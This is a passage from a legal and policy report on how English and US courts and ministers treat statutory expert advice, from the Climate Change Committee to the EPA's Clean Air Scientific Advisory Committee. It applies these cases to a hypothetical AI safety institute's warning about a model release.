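Neither country's courts normally decide how much weight the advice deserves, but English judges sometimes ask for good reasons when a public body departs from official guidance. The leading case is *Munjaz* (2005). A high-security psychiatric hospital's policy on secluding patients provided for fewer medical reviews than the national code of practice did. Lord Bingham said that the code was "guidance and not instruction", but also "much more than mere advice". Global Health Rights quotes him as saying that a hospital could depart from it only with great care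 and for cogent reasons, and that he expected judges to examine those reasons closely. The House of Lords found the hospital's reasons good enough, according to the Legal Action Group's *R (Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust*.

A court might not treat the institute's warning the same way. The code had unusual authority because an act provided for it, ministers had to consult before issuing it, and they laid it before Parliament. A warning that engineers wrote in a few days would lack all three, and a judge could easily class it as the "mere advice" that Bingham ranked below the code. But the wind farm case suggests that the institute's expertise would count in the warning's favour.

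Under a duty to have regard, the minister could lawfully decline to follow the institute's advice if she understood the main findings and weighed them against other considerations, such as the drawbacks of delay or the developer's promised safeguards. Her department would need an accurate summary, dated before the decision, and a note of how she dealt with the findings. If either was missing, a court could quash the refusal and order her to reconsider, but it could not order her to agree with the institute.

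### The duty to respond

English law has no general rule that ministers must give reasons, although many statutes require them and fairness sometimes does too. Where a duty exists, judges usually apply the standard that the House of Lords set in *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), a planning case. The reasons must be intelligible and adequate, so that a reader can see why the minister decided as she did and what she concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief and need not answer every point.

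A reply stating only that the minister had "carefully considered the institute's advice" would fail this test. In an adequate reply, which might be a page long, the minister could accept that the model helps attackers find flaws in software, explain that the developer will restrict that function to vetted customers, and state that the remaining risk does not justify a delay. The decision would not be unlawful merely because the institute's engineers thought it was a poor judgement.

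Critics can also check a published reply for errors. If the minister wrote that the developer had already fixed the weakness, and the institute's latest test showed that it had not, a court could quash the refusal because it rested on a mistake of fact, a risk she would have avoided by giving no reasons. Her department would therefore need to keep both the reply and the evidence for each claim in it.

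Judges have occasionally gone further and asked why a minister disagreed with the adviser. In *Bradley* (2008), the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, had found that official leaflets misled people about the safety of their pensions. The Court of Appeal held that the minister could reject her finding only if he had a rational reason for doing so. Holding a reasonable view of his own was not enough. If judges applied this to an institute, the minister would have to engage with its test results and could not simply prefer the developer's account. However, the decision depended on the ombudsman's statutory role. American courts work under different legislation and generally examine agencies' reasons more closely.

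If the minister did not answer, a court could order her to. It could also quash a refusal if her reasons were inadequate, although judges sometimes ask only for better reasons. Either order might come too late. If the act allowed thirty days for a reply, she could let the release go ahead and explain her decision nearly three weeks afterwards without breaking any rule.

### Binding advice

Suppose instead that the act obliges the minister to postpone a release whenever the institute certifies that a model gives material help with cyber attacks. Once the institute had issued a certificate, she would break the law by not postponing the release, however good her reasons. Her department would need to keep the certificate and evidence that it met the conditions in the act. Because she would have no choice left, a court could order her to postpone the release, whereas under any weaker grade of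 duty it could normally order her only to decide properly.

The dispute would then be about the certificate. In *Tameside*, the council would have had to obey a valid order from the Education Secretary. It won because he could give such an order only if the council was acting unreasonably, and the judges found no proper basis for thinking it was. Lord Wilberforce said that if a judgement depends on certain facts, a court must ask whether those facts exist. The developer in the example could argue that older models help attackers just as much, so this one adds nothing "material". Judges would then examine the institute's tests as closely as they now examine a minister's reasons, and the institute would need records that could withstand that scrutiny.

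### Who can sue, and what a court can order

A claimant in England needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter. Judges interpret this fairly generously and often accept campaign groups that bring a serious case in the public interest. A hospital trust that feared an attack on its computers would probably qualify too. An institute without legal personality, such as AISI, could not sue. An institute with separate personality might be able to, but it would be suing the minister who funds it. If the minister did postpone the release, the developer would be the obvious claimant.

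Claimants must bring claims promptly, normally within three months. They tend to combine several complaints in one case. In one judgment, for example, the High Court (2025) dealt with irrationality, the *Tameside* duty, the equality duty and inadequate consultation, and rejected a council's objection that the claimant had waited too long.

Judges usually send an unlawful decision back to the minister because Parliament gave the minister the power, and the minister has expert staff and answers to Parliament for the result. The Senior Courts Act 1981 lets the High Court substitute its own decision only if a court or tribunal made the original one and only one answer is possible, so the High Court cannot use this power to replace a minister's decision. Australian practice is similar. The claimant in *Plaintiff M1/2021* asked the court to quash the official's decision and compel the minister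 to use the power lawfully. After *Peko-Wallsend*, the government reconsidered the land grant (vLex, *Peko-Wallsend Ltd v Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and Northern Land Council*).

A claimant who wins may not get even a fresh decision. Ms Moseley challenged Haringey's consultation and obtained a declaration that it was unlawful. But the court refused to order a new consultation because the scheme would by then have been running for two years and the council might not want to change it.

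English judges must also refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one. A minister who had ignored the warning could argue that she would have declined anyway. Australian claimants face a similar obstacle. According to Daly's *Materiality and Morality*, four High Court judges held in 2021 that the claimant generally has to prove the error mattered.

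The ten-day deadline would be harder to overcome than any of these rules. *Tameside* was an exceptionally fast case because the school year was about to start. According to Hansard (1976), the government applied to the court on 18 June 1976 and got its first hearing 17 days later, on 5 July. The House of Lords announced the final result on 2 August. At that speed, the model would have been public for a week before the first hearing.

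Judges can deal with urgent applications within days or hours, so a claimant who learned of the warning early might get an order requiring the minister to reconsider before the release. A judge is much less likely to order a temporary postponement of the release, because that would in effect be using the minister's power for her and would burden a developer that had broken no law. After the release, a new decision could still matter if the developer ran the model on its own servers and the minister had the power to restrict it. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, a court could do little more than declare that the minister had acted unlawfully.

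Legal duties can influence ministers even if no one goes to court. In the Government Legal Profession's *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), a guide for civil servants, the head of the profession explains that departmental lawyers can advise on how likely a legal challenge is, whether it would succeed and what effect it would have. If the minister in the example had no specific duty, the lawyers would tell her that she could safely say nothing. If she had a duty to have regard to the advice or respond to it, they would ask to see the summary and the draft reasons before she decided, and that request might lead someone to read the institute's findings more carefully.

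### When national security limits review

A warning about cyber attacks is the sort of document a government wants to keep secret. Outsiders who do not know the warning exists cannot sue over it. If they find out, the minister can ask the court to keep the document out of the case on public interest grounds. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the government can also ask for a closed hearing, in which the judge sees the secret evidence but the claimant does not. A security-cleared lawyer represents the claimant's interests, but normally cannot discuss the evidence with the claimant after seeing it.

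National security can even excuse a failure to consult. In 1984 the government banned trade unions at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, without consulting the staff. The House of Lords held that past practice would have entitled the unions to consultation, but that national security outweighed that right because advance notice could have provoked disruption. The judges required evidence that security was the government's real reason. A minister would find it harder to use this excuse for not consulting an AI safety institute, because its staff could hold security clearance and would already know about the danger.

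Judges also defer to ministers on how serious a security risk is. In the *Begum* case of 2021, about a woman who had joined Islamic State as a teenager, the Supreme Court criticised the Court of Appeal for making its own assessment of national security. The same deference would protect the minister who declined to postpone the release. She could argue that she had weighed the cyber threat against intelligence she could not disclose, and a judge would be slow to disagree. If the act required a public response, she might publish only a general statement that the institute had raised a security concern and that other measures were in place. A claimant who had not seen the warning would struggle to show that the minister had not answered its main point.

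## How have British ministers treated advice they must seek or answer?

The general law sets only a minimum standard for how ministers must treat advice. The records of four British bodies show what ministers do in practice, under duties that range from asking for advice to implementing it.

| Body | What it advises on | What the minister must do | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Committee | Limits on greenhouse gas emissions, and progress in meeting them | Take its advice into account before setting a limit, publish reasons for choosing a different one, and answer its yearly progress report | Climate Change Act 2008, sections 9 and 37 |
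| Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs | Which drugs the law should control | Consult it before changing the controls by order | Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, sections 2 and 2B |
| Low Pay Commission | The minimum wage | Give Parliament reasons for departing from its recommendations on the rates | National Minimum Wage Act 1998, sections 5 and 6 |
| Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation | Vaccination programmes | In England, carry out a recommendation that meets four conditions | Health Protection (Vaccination) Regulations 2009 |

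### Climate Change Committee: setting the targets

The *Climate Change Act 2008* created the Climate Change Committee (CCC) as a body with its own legal personality. Ministers can give it directions about its work, but section 42 bars them from directing the content of its advice. Section 40 also lets them decide the size of its grant and attach conditions.

The committee is best known for recommending carbon budgets, which cap the greenhouse gases that Britain may emit over five years. Ministers must set each budget about 12 years ahead, and the committee must send its advice, with reasons, at least six months before the deadline. Section 9 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* then requires the minister to take the advice into account before laying the budget before Parliament. A minister who chooses a different level from the one recommended must publish the reasons.

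The table below draws on a comparison in *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018) for the first five budgets and on the UK Government's *Carbon budgets* page for the last two. Tonnes include other greenhouse gases, converted to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

| Budget | What the committee advised | What Parliament set |
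|---|---|---|
| First to third (2008–2022) | A 34% cut from 1990 levels by 2020, rising to 42% after a global climate deal | The 34% cut; the expected deal did not happen |
| Fourth (2023–2027) | A 50% cut by 2025, and tighter second and third budgets | The 50% cut, subject to a review; the earlier budgets stayed as they were |
| Fifth (2028–2032) | A 57% cut by 2030, counting international shipping | The 57% cut, without shipping |
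| Sixth (2033–2037) | 965 million tonnes | 965 million tonnes |
| Seventh (2038–2042) | 535 million tonnes | 535 million tonnes |

No government has ever gone against the Climate Change Committee's advice on the level of a carbon budget, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the seventh budget. Ministers have sometimes dropped other advice that came with the recommended figures. The Treasury and others opposed the fourth budget in 2011, and the government kept the recommended figure only after agreeing to review it. The committee told the review that there was no legal or economic basis for a change, and the figure stayed the same. But ministers never followed the committee's advice to tighten the second and third budgets. By 2018 they wanted to use the slack in those budgets to make up for missing later ones, which the committee also advised against.

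The requirement to publish reasons did little to prevent this because it applies only when a minister sets a budget at a different level from the one recommended. A minister who adopts the recommended level can ignore related advice without publishing reasons. Persistence helped the committee more on shipping, which ministers left out of the fifth budget in 2016 but included, along with aviation, when they set the sixth in 2021.

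The seventh budget met more political opposition. The government told Parliament on 2 June 2026 that it had accepted the committee's figure (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 2nd June 2026*, 2026). MPs approved the budget by a comfortable majority later that month, with the Conservatives and Reform UK against (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*, 2026). Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, had promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act, and repeal would end the duty to consider the committee's advice.

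### Climate Change Committee: carrying them out

Ministers adopted the seventh budget before publishing a plan to meet it. Beament reports in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* that officials said the plan would follow as soon as practicable after Parliament's vote. The committee advises on delivery in its yearly progress report, normally due by 30 June. Section 37 of the act gives ministers until 15 October to lay a response to "the points raised".

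Ministers have accepted far less of this advice. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) matched the recommendations in the progress reports from 2009 to 2020 with the government's written responses. It found responses to 592 of the 700 recommendations and classed each response as an acceptance, a rejection or non-committal. The uptake rate was 23%. The abstract puts full acceptance at 2%, but describes this in one place as a share of the accepted recommendations (about three) and in another as a share of all recommendations (about twelve).

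CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research, reports that ministers rejected 47% of the 484 recommendations on cutting emissions and gave non-committal answers to another 31%. They rejected 49% of the 108 recommendations on adapting to climate change and gave non-committal answers to another 24%.

Among recommendations on cutting emissions, ministers were over four times more likely to accept one that covered several sectors of the economy than one that covered a single sector. They were less likely to accept those that concerned buildings and included a target or deadline, and more likely to reject those addressed to a department without legal responsibility for climate change. On adaptation, a repeated recommendation was nearly five times more likely to succeed than a new one.

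Some of these patterns suggest that an adviser can raise its uptake rate by asking for less, because a broad recommendation with no date commits a minister to very little. The study measured written acceptance, so it cannot show how many accepted recommendations ministers carried out, or whether they later acted on any they had first rejected.

The government reported a very different figure in 2023, when it claimed to be acting on 85% of the committee's priority recommendations. ICE, the civil engineers' professional body, points out that it was doing so mainly through existing commitments. The two figures cover different years and different sets of recommendations. But a minister can report a high uptake rate without changing anything, by describing old programmes as action on new recommendations.

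Despite the low uptake rate, Britain met its first three carbon budgets, according to the Climate Change Committee. In 2018 there was concern that it would miss the fourth and fifth, but the committee now considers both on track, according to Zemo's *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report* (2026). Emissions from transport and buildings remain the biggest problems. Averchenkova and her co-authors had found that ministers overlooked the committee's advice on buildings, among other areas.

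MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee saw a similar gap in March 2026, when they reported on the seventh carbon budget. They complained that decisions such as airport expansion made net zero look like a "conditional ambition rather than a binding national obligation", according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*.

### Does the committee influence Parliament?

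Advice that ministers reject can still help their critics. To see how politicians used the committee's work, Averchenkova and colleagues searched Hansard from December 2008 to May 2018 and found 856 mentions of the committee and its adaptation branch in 379 sittings. They also read the two Houses' six debates on the first five carbon budgets.

Labour MPs, who were in opposition for most of the period, made about 60% of the mentions in the Commons, and Conservatives made just under 25%. In the budget debates, about two-thirds of the references that took a position on the government were critical of it. Every speaker who cited the committee while calling for action wanted more ambition on climate change. No prime minister had mentioned it.

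A mention does not prove that the committee changed anyone's mind. An MP who already wanted tougher policy could cite the committee for support. Lord Deben, its chair at the time, made 5.8% of the mentions himself. The study discloses that Fankhauser used to be a member of the committee.

Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, found little evidence that governments used the Climate Change Committee merely to justify decisions they had already made. In a follow-up on debates between March 2023 and March 2025, Averchenkova, Machani and Pabreja (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, found that government members now cited the committee mostly to defend investment in fossil fuels and reversals of climate policy, while opposition members used its evidence to demand more ambition. They conclude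 that governments can misrepresent the committee's findings because its advice does not bind them.

### The High Court rulings of 2022 and 2024

The 2018 study warned that ministers risked judicial review if they kept neglecting the committee's policy advice. Campaigners won their first case four years later, but the court decided it on a different duty. Section 13 of the act requires the minister to prepare policies that the minister considers will meet the carbon budgets, and section 14 requires a report to Parliament on those policies.

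The campaign groups Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged the government's Net Zero Strategy of October 2021 in court. Officials had estimated savings that added up to about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget, but had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute. In July 2022 the High Court held that the minister could not properly judge the plan without these figures, and that the published strategy gave Parliament too little information. The court gave the government until the end of March 2023 to produce a new report.

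The same groups challenged the replacement, the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan, and won again in May 2024 on four of their five grounds. The minister had assumed that every policy would achieve its full emissions cuts, but officials had not given him enough information about which ones might fall short. The government, by then under Labour, published a third plan in October 2025. In 2026 another group, Carbon Reckoning, was raising money for a new legal challenge to climate policy.

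In both cases, the court criticised what officials had told the minister, as the Australian judges did in *Peko-Wallsend*. It did not decide that the policies were too weak or order ministers to adopt the committee's recommendations. The campaigners could get a court to examine the plans because Parliament had attached a duty to the target itself. If ministers had only had to reply to the committee each year, sending a reply would have been enough.

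### Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs

The drugs council has the least legal power over ministers of the four bodies. The *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* requires it to keep under review drugs whose misuse could cause a social problem, and to advise ministers. The act sorts controlled drugs into classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for class A. Under section 2, the Home Secretary must consult the council or receive its recommendation before asking Parliament to approve an order that adds, removes or reclassifies a drug.

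Section 2B of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 applies a similar rule to temporary bans, except that in urgent cases the Home Secretary need only consult the council's chair or the chair's delegate. The act does not require the Home Secretary to follow the advice or give reasons for rejecting it.

Ministers have rejected it in three well-known cases:

- **Cannabis:** Ministers moved it from class B to class C in 2004 on the council's advice. In 2008, after another review, most of the council's members wanted to leave it there. Jacqui Smith, the Home Secretary, moved it back to class B from January 2009, citing the possible effect of stronger varieties on young people's mental health.
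- **Khat:** This is a leaf that people chew as a stimulant, mainly in communities from East Africa and Yemen. The council advised against a ban in January 2013 because it found too little evidence of harm. Theresa May announced one that July, arguing partly that Britain could become a smuggling hub for European countries that had already banned khat. It became a class C drug in June 2014.
- **Nitrous oxide:** In March 2023 the council advised against controlling laughing gas under the 1971 Act, though it recognised that heavy use can damage nerves. Later that month, ministers announced a ban as part of a plan against anti-social behaviour. It took effect in November 2023.

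Ministers had met the legal requirement by consulting the council each time. They also had reasons beyond pharmacology, such as smuggling and public nuisance, which an elected minister is entitled to weigh. But the council's remit under the act includes social problems as well as medical harm, so ministers could not dismiss its advice as purely scientific.

Nobody appears to have published an uptake rate for the council comparable to the one in the climate study. The three cases are a poor substitute, because ministers have also accepted many of the council's proposals to control new synthetic drugs, which attract much less attention. In all three cases, the minister wanted stricter control than the council did. The council seems to have the least influence when following its advice would make a minister look soft on drugs.

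Ministers can also avoid the duty to consult by changing the law through a bill instead of an order. The Drugs Act 2005 put fresh magic mushrooms in class A this way. A House of Commons committee complained the following year that this went against the spirit of the 1971 Act and gave the council too little chance to examine the evidence.

The council's members have little protection. Under Schedule 1 of the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*, the Home Secretary appoints all of them, at least twenty, and chooses the chair. In October 2009 Alan Johnson, Smith's successor, dismissed the chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt. Nutt had criticised the cannabis decision in a lecture and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs, including cannabis and ecstasy. Johnson said that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. At least five other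 members resigned in protest.

Johnson reasonably objected that it is difficult to work with an adviser who publicly attacks a decision. But Nutt was largely repeating his scientific conclusions about relative harm, and an adviser who may discuss only the evidence that supports the minister is of little use to Parliament. In 2010 the government issued principles on scientific advice that recognised advisers' academic freedom. In a 2011 working protocol, the Home Secretary agreed to write to or meet the chair before announcing the rejection of important advice. Both were administrative promises and did not change the Home Secretary's power over appointments.

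### Low Pay Commission

The Low Pay Commission recommends minimum wage rates. The National Minimum Wage Act 1998 required ministers to ask for its advice before they set the first rates. Since then the act has allowed but not required them to refer questions to the commission, and they have done so nearly every year. If ministers choose a rate other than the one the commission recommends, they must lay a statement of their reasons before Parliament.

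Ministers appear to have accepted every level the commission has recommended for the main adult rate, from £3.60 an hour in April 1999 to £12.71 in April 2026, an uptake rate of 100%. There is no published uptake rate for all the commission's recommendations, but it would be lower because ministers have changed several of the rates it recommended for young workers and apprentices.

In 1999 the Low Pay Commission recommended a minimum wage of £3.20 an hour for workers aged 18 to 20, but ministers set it at £3.00 and applied it to 21-year-olds as well. They did not accept the commission's repeated advice to pay 21-year-olds the adult rate until 2010. In 2013 ministers were more generous than the commission, raising the apprentice rate from £2.65 to £2.68 when it had recommended a freeze.

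The clearest test of the duty to give reasons came in 2015, when the commission recommended an apprentice rate of £2.80, an increase of seven pence, but ministers chose £3.30. They argued that higher pay would make apprenticeships more attractive. Having to explain the decision did little to discourage them, because a large pay rise was not embarrassing to announce shortly before a general election.

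Later in 2015 the Chancellor, George Osborne, announced the National Living Wage, a higher minimum for workers aged 25 and over, without first asking for the commission's recommendation. He set a target of 60% of median earnings by 2020, which a later government raised to two-thirds. The commission then advised on how quickly to reach the target. The high uptake of its advice since 2016 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because ministers had already determined much of what it would recommend by setting the targets.

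Another explanation for the commission's success is its membership. Three of its nine members have a trade union background, three have an employer background and three, including the chair, are independent. They nearly always make a unanimous recommendation. A minister who accepts it can tell unions and businesses that people from their own side agreed to the figure. Rejecting it would reopen an argument the members had already settled.

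This probably makes the advice easier to accept, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The same unions and employers negotiated the youth and apprentice rates that ministers changed. Ministers have also accepted every headline carbon budget from the climate committee, whose members represent no interest groups. Both the adult wage and the carbon budgets involve an adviser proposing one number, which a minister can adopt with a single piece of secondary legislation.

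### Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation

Only the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) can give advice that binds the minister. The Health Protection (Vaccination) Regulations 2009 require the Health Secretary to carry out its recommendation in England, so far as is reasonably practicable, if the recommendation meets four conditions:

1. It concerns a new national vaccination programme or a change to an existing one.
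2. It answers a question that the Health Secretary referred to the committee.
3. It rests on an assessment showing that the vaccination is cost-effective.
4. It does not concern vaccination for travel or for people's work.

The Health Secretary therefore controls which questions can lead to a binding answer. The committee can study another vaccine on its own initiative and publish its advice, but the Health Secretary would not have to follow it. Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish ministers can also use the committee's advice, but the regulations do not bind them. Because the duty is in regulations, ministers could revoke it without an act of Parliament, although Parliament could object.

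The cost condition protects the health budget. In the 2010s the committee normally wanted a vaccine to cost no more than about £20,000 for each extra year of healthy life. In 2014 it recommended a meningitis B vaccine for babies, but only if the government could buy it at a cost-effective price. The government took about a year to negotiate a deal with the manufacturers.

No one has published a figure for how often ministers follow the committee's advice. The dates of four prominent recommendations show how long ministers took to put them into practice, though it is unconfirmed whether each one met all four conditions.

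| Vaccination | Committee's recommendation | Start in England | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis B, for babies | March 2014 | September 2015 | 17 months |
| Human papillomavirus (HPV), for boys | July 2018 | September 2019 | 14 months |
| Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), for older adults and pregnant women | June 2023 | September 2024 | 14 months |
| Chickenpox, for young children | November 2023 | January 2026 | 26 months |

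Ministers carried out all four. A new programme takes time because the health service has to buy doses and train staff. But the regulations set no deadline, and a slow minister could argue that acting sooner was not "reasonably practicable". No court appears to have decided when a delay becomes unlawful.

The regulations oblige a minister to provide vaccines that the committee recommends, but they do not stop the minister from providing one that it has declined to recommend. On 3 September 2021 the committee declined to advise Covid-19 vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15, because it judged the health benefit too small. It suggested that ministers ask the chief medical officers of the four nations about wider effects, such as missed schooling. Ten days later the officers recommended one dose for the whole age group, and ministers agreed.

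Ministers can still use the committee's negative advice to defend an unpopular decision. In 2016 more than 800,000 people signed a petition asking for the meningitis B vaccine for all children up to age 11, after a two-year-old girl died of the disease. The government refused, relying on the committee's advice that vaccinating older children would not be cost-effective. This may help explain why ministers tolerate such a strong duty. They give up some control over spending, but they can cite expert advice when they turn down a sympathetic case.

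### Adopting a target and carrying it out

The grade of duty does not predict how often ministers take the advice. They have accepted nearly all recommendations on wage rates, where the duty only requires them to give reasons. The climate committee had the same expertise, independence and reputation throughout its dealings with the same government, yet ministers accepted all its headline carbon budgets and only 23% of the progress-report recommendations they answered.

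Differences between the two climate duties may explain part of the gap. Ministers must consider advice on a carbon budget before they set it and publish reasons if they choose another level, whereas they can answer a progress report after the event and in general terms. A more likely explanation is that ministers must do different things to follow each kind of advice. Setting a carbon budget is one decision by one minister, and most of the cost falls after that minister has left office. Following recommendations to insulate homes or change farming takes money now, and often the cooperation of a department with other priorities.

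A new minimum wage takes effect within months, so distance in time is not essential. But employers pay most of it, and the minister can introduce it without another department. Vaccination falls in between, because one minister decides but the health service has to do the work, and the results have arrived a year or two later even under a binding duty.

Four bodies are too few to distinguish between these explanations, particularly since Parliament and ministers chose each duty to suit the subject. But ministers accepted binding advice only where they control the questions, which suggests that the two may be linked. The climate committee and the drugs council can both raise problems that no minister asked about, and ministers are free to reject their advice on them.

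An AI safety institute would give both kinds of advice. A warning that one model should not go on sale next week would call for a single decision, as a wage recommendation does, though the developer would object much more strongly than most employers. Advice to prepare hospitals and power companies for attacks by AI agents would resemble the climate committee's progress reports, because a minister could accept it in full immediately and the hospitals might still be no safer a year later.

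## How have US agencies treated advice they must answer?

American agencies must also answer some of their expert advisers. If an agency rejects advice while making a rule, opponents of the rule can challenge the agency's explanation in court. The judges may examine the explanation closely, and may cancel the rule or send it back to the agency. The British duties to give reasons depend mostly on a minister's fear of criticism, so the American ones ought to be stronger.

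### How a court reviews an agency's reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on this standard is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. The road safety agency withdrew the order in 1981, under a new president. It reasoned that most manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that drivers could easily detach, so the order might save few lives.

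The U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained the withdrawal, and told it to reconsider or to keep or amend the order. The agency had not considered requiring airbags, which it could have done if detachable belts were the problem. The justices disagreed about how much a change of government should count. The legal scholar Pierce (2026) recounts that William Rehnquist and three colleagues dissented in part. Rehnquist thought that a new administration, having been chosen by voters, could reasonably reassess a rule's costs and benefits.

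Under the *State Farm* test, an agency loses if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, overlooked an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to reflect expertise. Judges consider only the reasons the agency gave and the evidence it had when it decided, so its lawyers cannot supply new reasons in court. Judges do not overturn a decision merely because they would have decided differently, and they are especially reluctant to overrule an agency on scientific questions.

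Advice can count in court even if no statute requires the agency to answer it. In 2009, judges considered the views of the Environmental Protection Agency's own staff when reviewing the agency's limits on air pollution. Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) observes that the views of career staff and independent advisers carry weight in court even after political appointees override them. A written warning from government engineers may therefore matter more than the engineers' legal status suggests.

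This only helps if a court can review the decision. The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover decisions by the president, and another act exempts most export control decisions from it. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models took the form of an export restriction, so a court would probably not have asked how the department treated CAISI's findings.

### Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee

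The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for common air pollutants. Under the Clean Air Act, primary limits protect health "with an adequate margin of safety", and secondary limits protect other things, such as crops and visibility. The EPA must review each limit at least every five years. Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee in 1977 to advise on these reviews. The committee has seven members, and other experts join them for particular pollutants.

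The committee's advice should arrive about a year before the EPA's deadline, as a later court opinion published by FindLaw notes. The EPA need not follow the advice, but if a limit differs from the advice "in any important respect", the agency must explain why, both when it proposes the limit and when it adopts it.

Objectors have brought several cases about this duty to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air standards. The table shows the court's rulings on four limits. The secondary limits have their own units because visibility and plant damage depend on the time of day or the season.

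| Limit | What the committee advised | Why the EPA disagreed | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, annual health limit (2006) | 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic metre | It kept the limit at 15 because it considered some of the committee's evidence more relevant to the daily limit | Sent back |
| Fine particles, visibility (2006) | A separate midday limit of 20 to 30 micrograms | The health limits would give similar protection | Sent back |
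| Ozone, health (2008) | 0.060 to 0.070 parts per million | It chose 0.075 because the evidence of harm became less certain at lower levels | Upheld |
| Ozone, plants (2008) | A separate seasonal limit of 7 to 15 ppm-hours | The health limit would give similar protection | Sent back |

### Fine particles: an explanation that failed

Fine particles come mainly from engines, power stations and other burning. In 2006 the EPA cut its daily limit for them from 65 micrograms to 35 but left the annual limit at 15, where it had been since 1997. The committee objected that the annual limit was too high. Studies of eight Canadian cities, Phoenix and a county in California had found that short periods of pollution harmed people's health in places where the annual average was below 15.

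The EPA did not dispute the findings. It replied that it was "more appropriate" to use studies of short-term exposure to set the daily limit and studies of long-term exposure to set the annual one. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit held that this did not adequately explain why the agency had rejected the committee's advice. The EPA had used short-term studies to help set the annual limit in 1997 and could not justify the change.

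The judges then checked whether the daily limit alone could deal with short-term harm. The limit allowed about six days a year above 35 micrograms. The EPA expected that measures to clean up the worst days would also reduce pollution on ordinary days, as had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, but controls on other pollutants had probably caused those improvements. Places that already met the daily limit would not have to improve, even though the EPA accepted that people suffered harm across a wide range of pollution levels.

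The EPA had also dismissed two studies of children's lungs by pointing out weaknesses in each. The judges thought it had done so too hastily, because the studies supported each other and the EPA's own scientific review had treated them as related.

However, the EPA won on one point where it had rejected the committee's view. A computer model had estimated that about 3,700 people in nine cities would die early each year under the EPA's limits, and that an annual limit of 12 might prevent 80% of those deaths. The committee and the agency's staff considered the model reliable. The EPA answered that the underlying studies could not show whether particles were harmless below some level, so the model would always predict that a lower limit saved more lives. The judges accepted this because the EPA had identified a specific weakness and explained why it mattered.

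The committee tried to strengthen its case with a letter on 29 September 2006, but the head of the EPA had just signed the final rule. The judges refused to consider the letter. Advisers who want a court to consider their views have to put them in writing before the agency decides.

The visibility limit failed partly because the EPA had never decided how much visibility the public needed, although the act required it to. The EPA had also based its case on one version of the committee's proposal. It calculated that 27% of counties would break its health limits and 24% would break that version, and concluded that the health limits were at least as strict. The same table showed that between 47% and 85% of counties would break six other versions, and the committee had already warned the EPA that the similarity was a "numerical coincidence".

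The judges sent the limits back without cancelling them, because a weak limit protected people better than none. The annual limit stayed at 15 until the EPA lowered it to 12 in December 2012, nearly four years after the ruling. President Obama had taken office a month before the ruling, so the change of government may also have contributed to the lower limit. On visibility, the EPA responded to the ruling by setting a target and concluding that the existing limits met it, so it explained the limits better but left them unchanged.

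### Ozone: an explanation that sufficed

Ozone irritates the lungs and can trigger asthma attacks. In 2006 all 23 scientists on the committee's ozone panel recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million. The EPA chose 0.075 in March 2008. Several states and health groups argued that it had not properly explained why it departed from the recommendation, but the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013).

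According to the judges, the EPA must give a sound scientific reason if it disputes the committee's science. If it accepts the science but would tolerate a different amount of risk, it may explain that as a policy choice, and judges will defer to that choice much more readily.

The EPA had written only in general terms that the evidence became less certain below 0.075. The judges said that this explanation would have been unacceptable if the committee had concluded that ozone was likely to harm people at 0.070. But the committee never made clear whether it had reached that conclusion or wanted a larger margin of safety. Congress had left the size of the margin to the EPA, so a policy explanation was enough.

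The committee's members also disagreed about an important experiment in which a researcher exposed thirty volunteers to ozone. At 0.060 parts per million, at most six of them lost a tenth or more of their lung function. One of the EPA's scientific advisers called the number of data points "pitiful". The judges cited such comments when they accepted that the EPA could treat the result as inconclusive.

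An AI safety institute could lose an argument in the same way if it only recommended that a minister delay a model, because the minister could answer that the public should accept the risk. If the institute reported what the model had done in tests and how confident its staff were before recommending a delay, the minister would have to dispute the findings or openly accept the danger.

The ruling did not mean that the EPA's limit was wise. Lazarus (2013), a law professor, points out that Lisa Jackson, who became head of the EPA in 2009, had criticised the limit as too weak when she announced that the agency would reconsider it. President Obama stopped the reconsideration in 2011, and the EPA then defended the limit in court. In 2015 it adopted 0.070, the top of the range that the committee had recommended nine years earlier.

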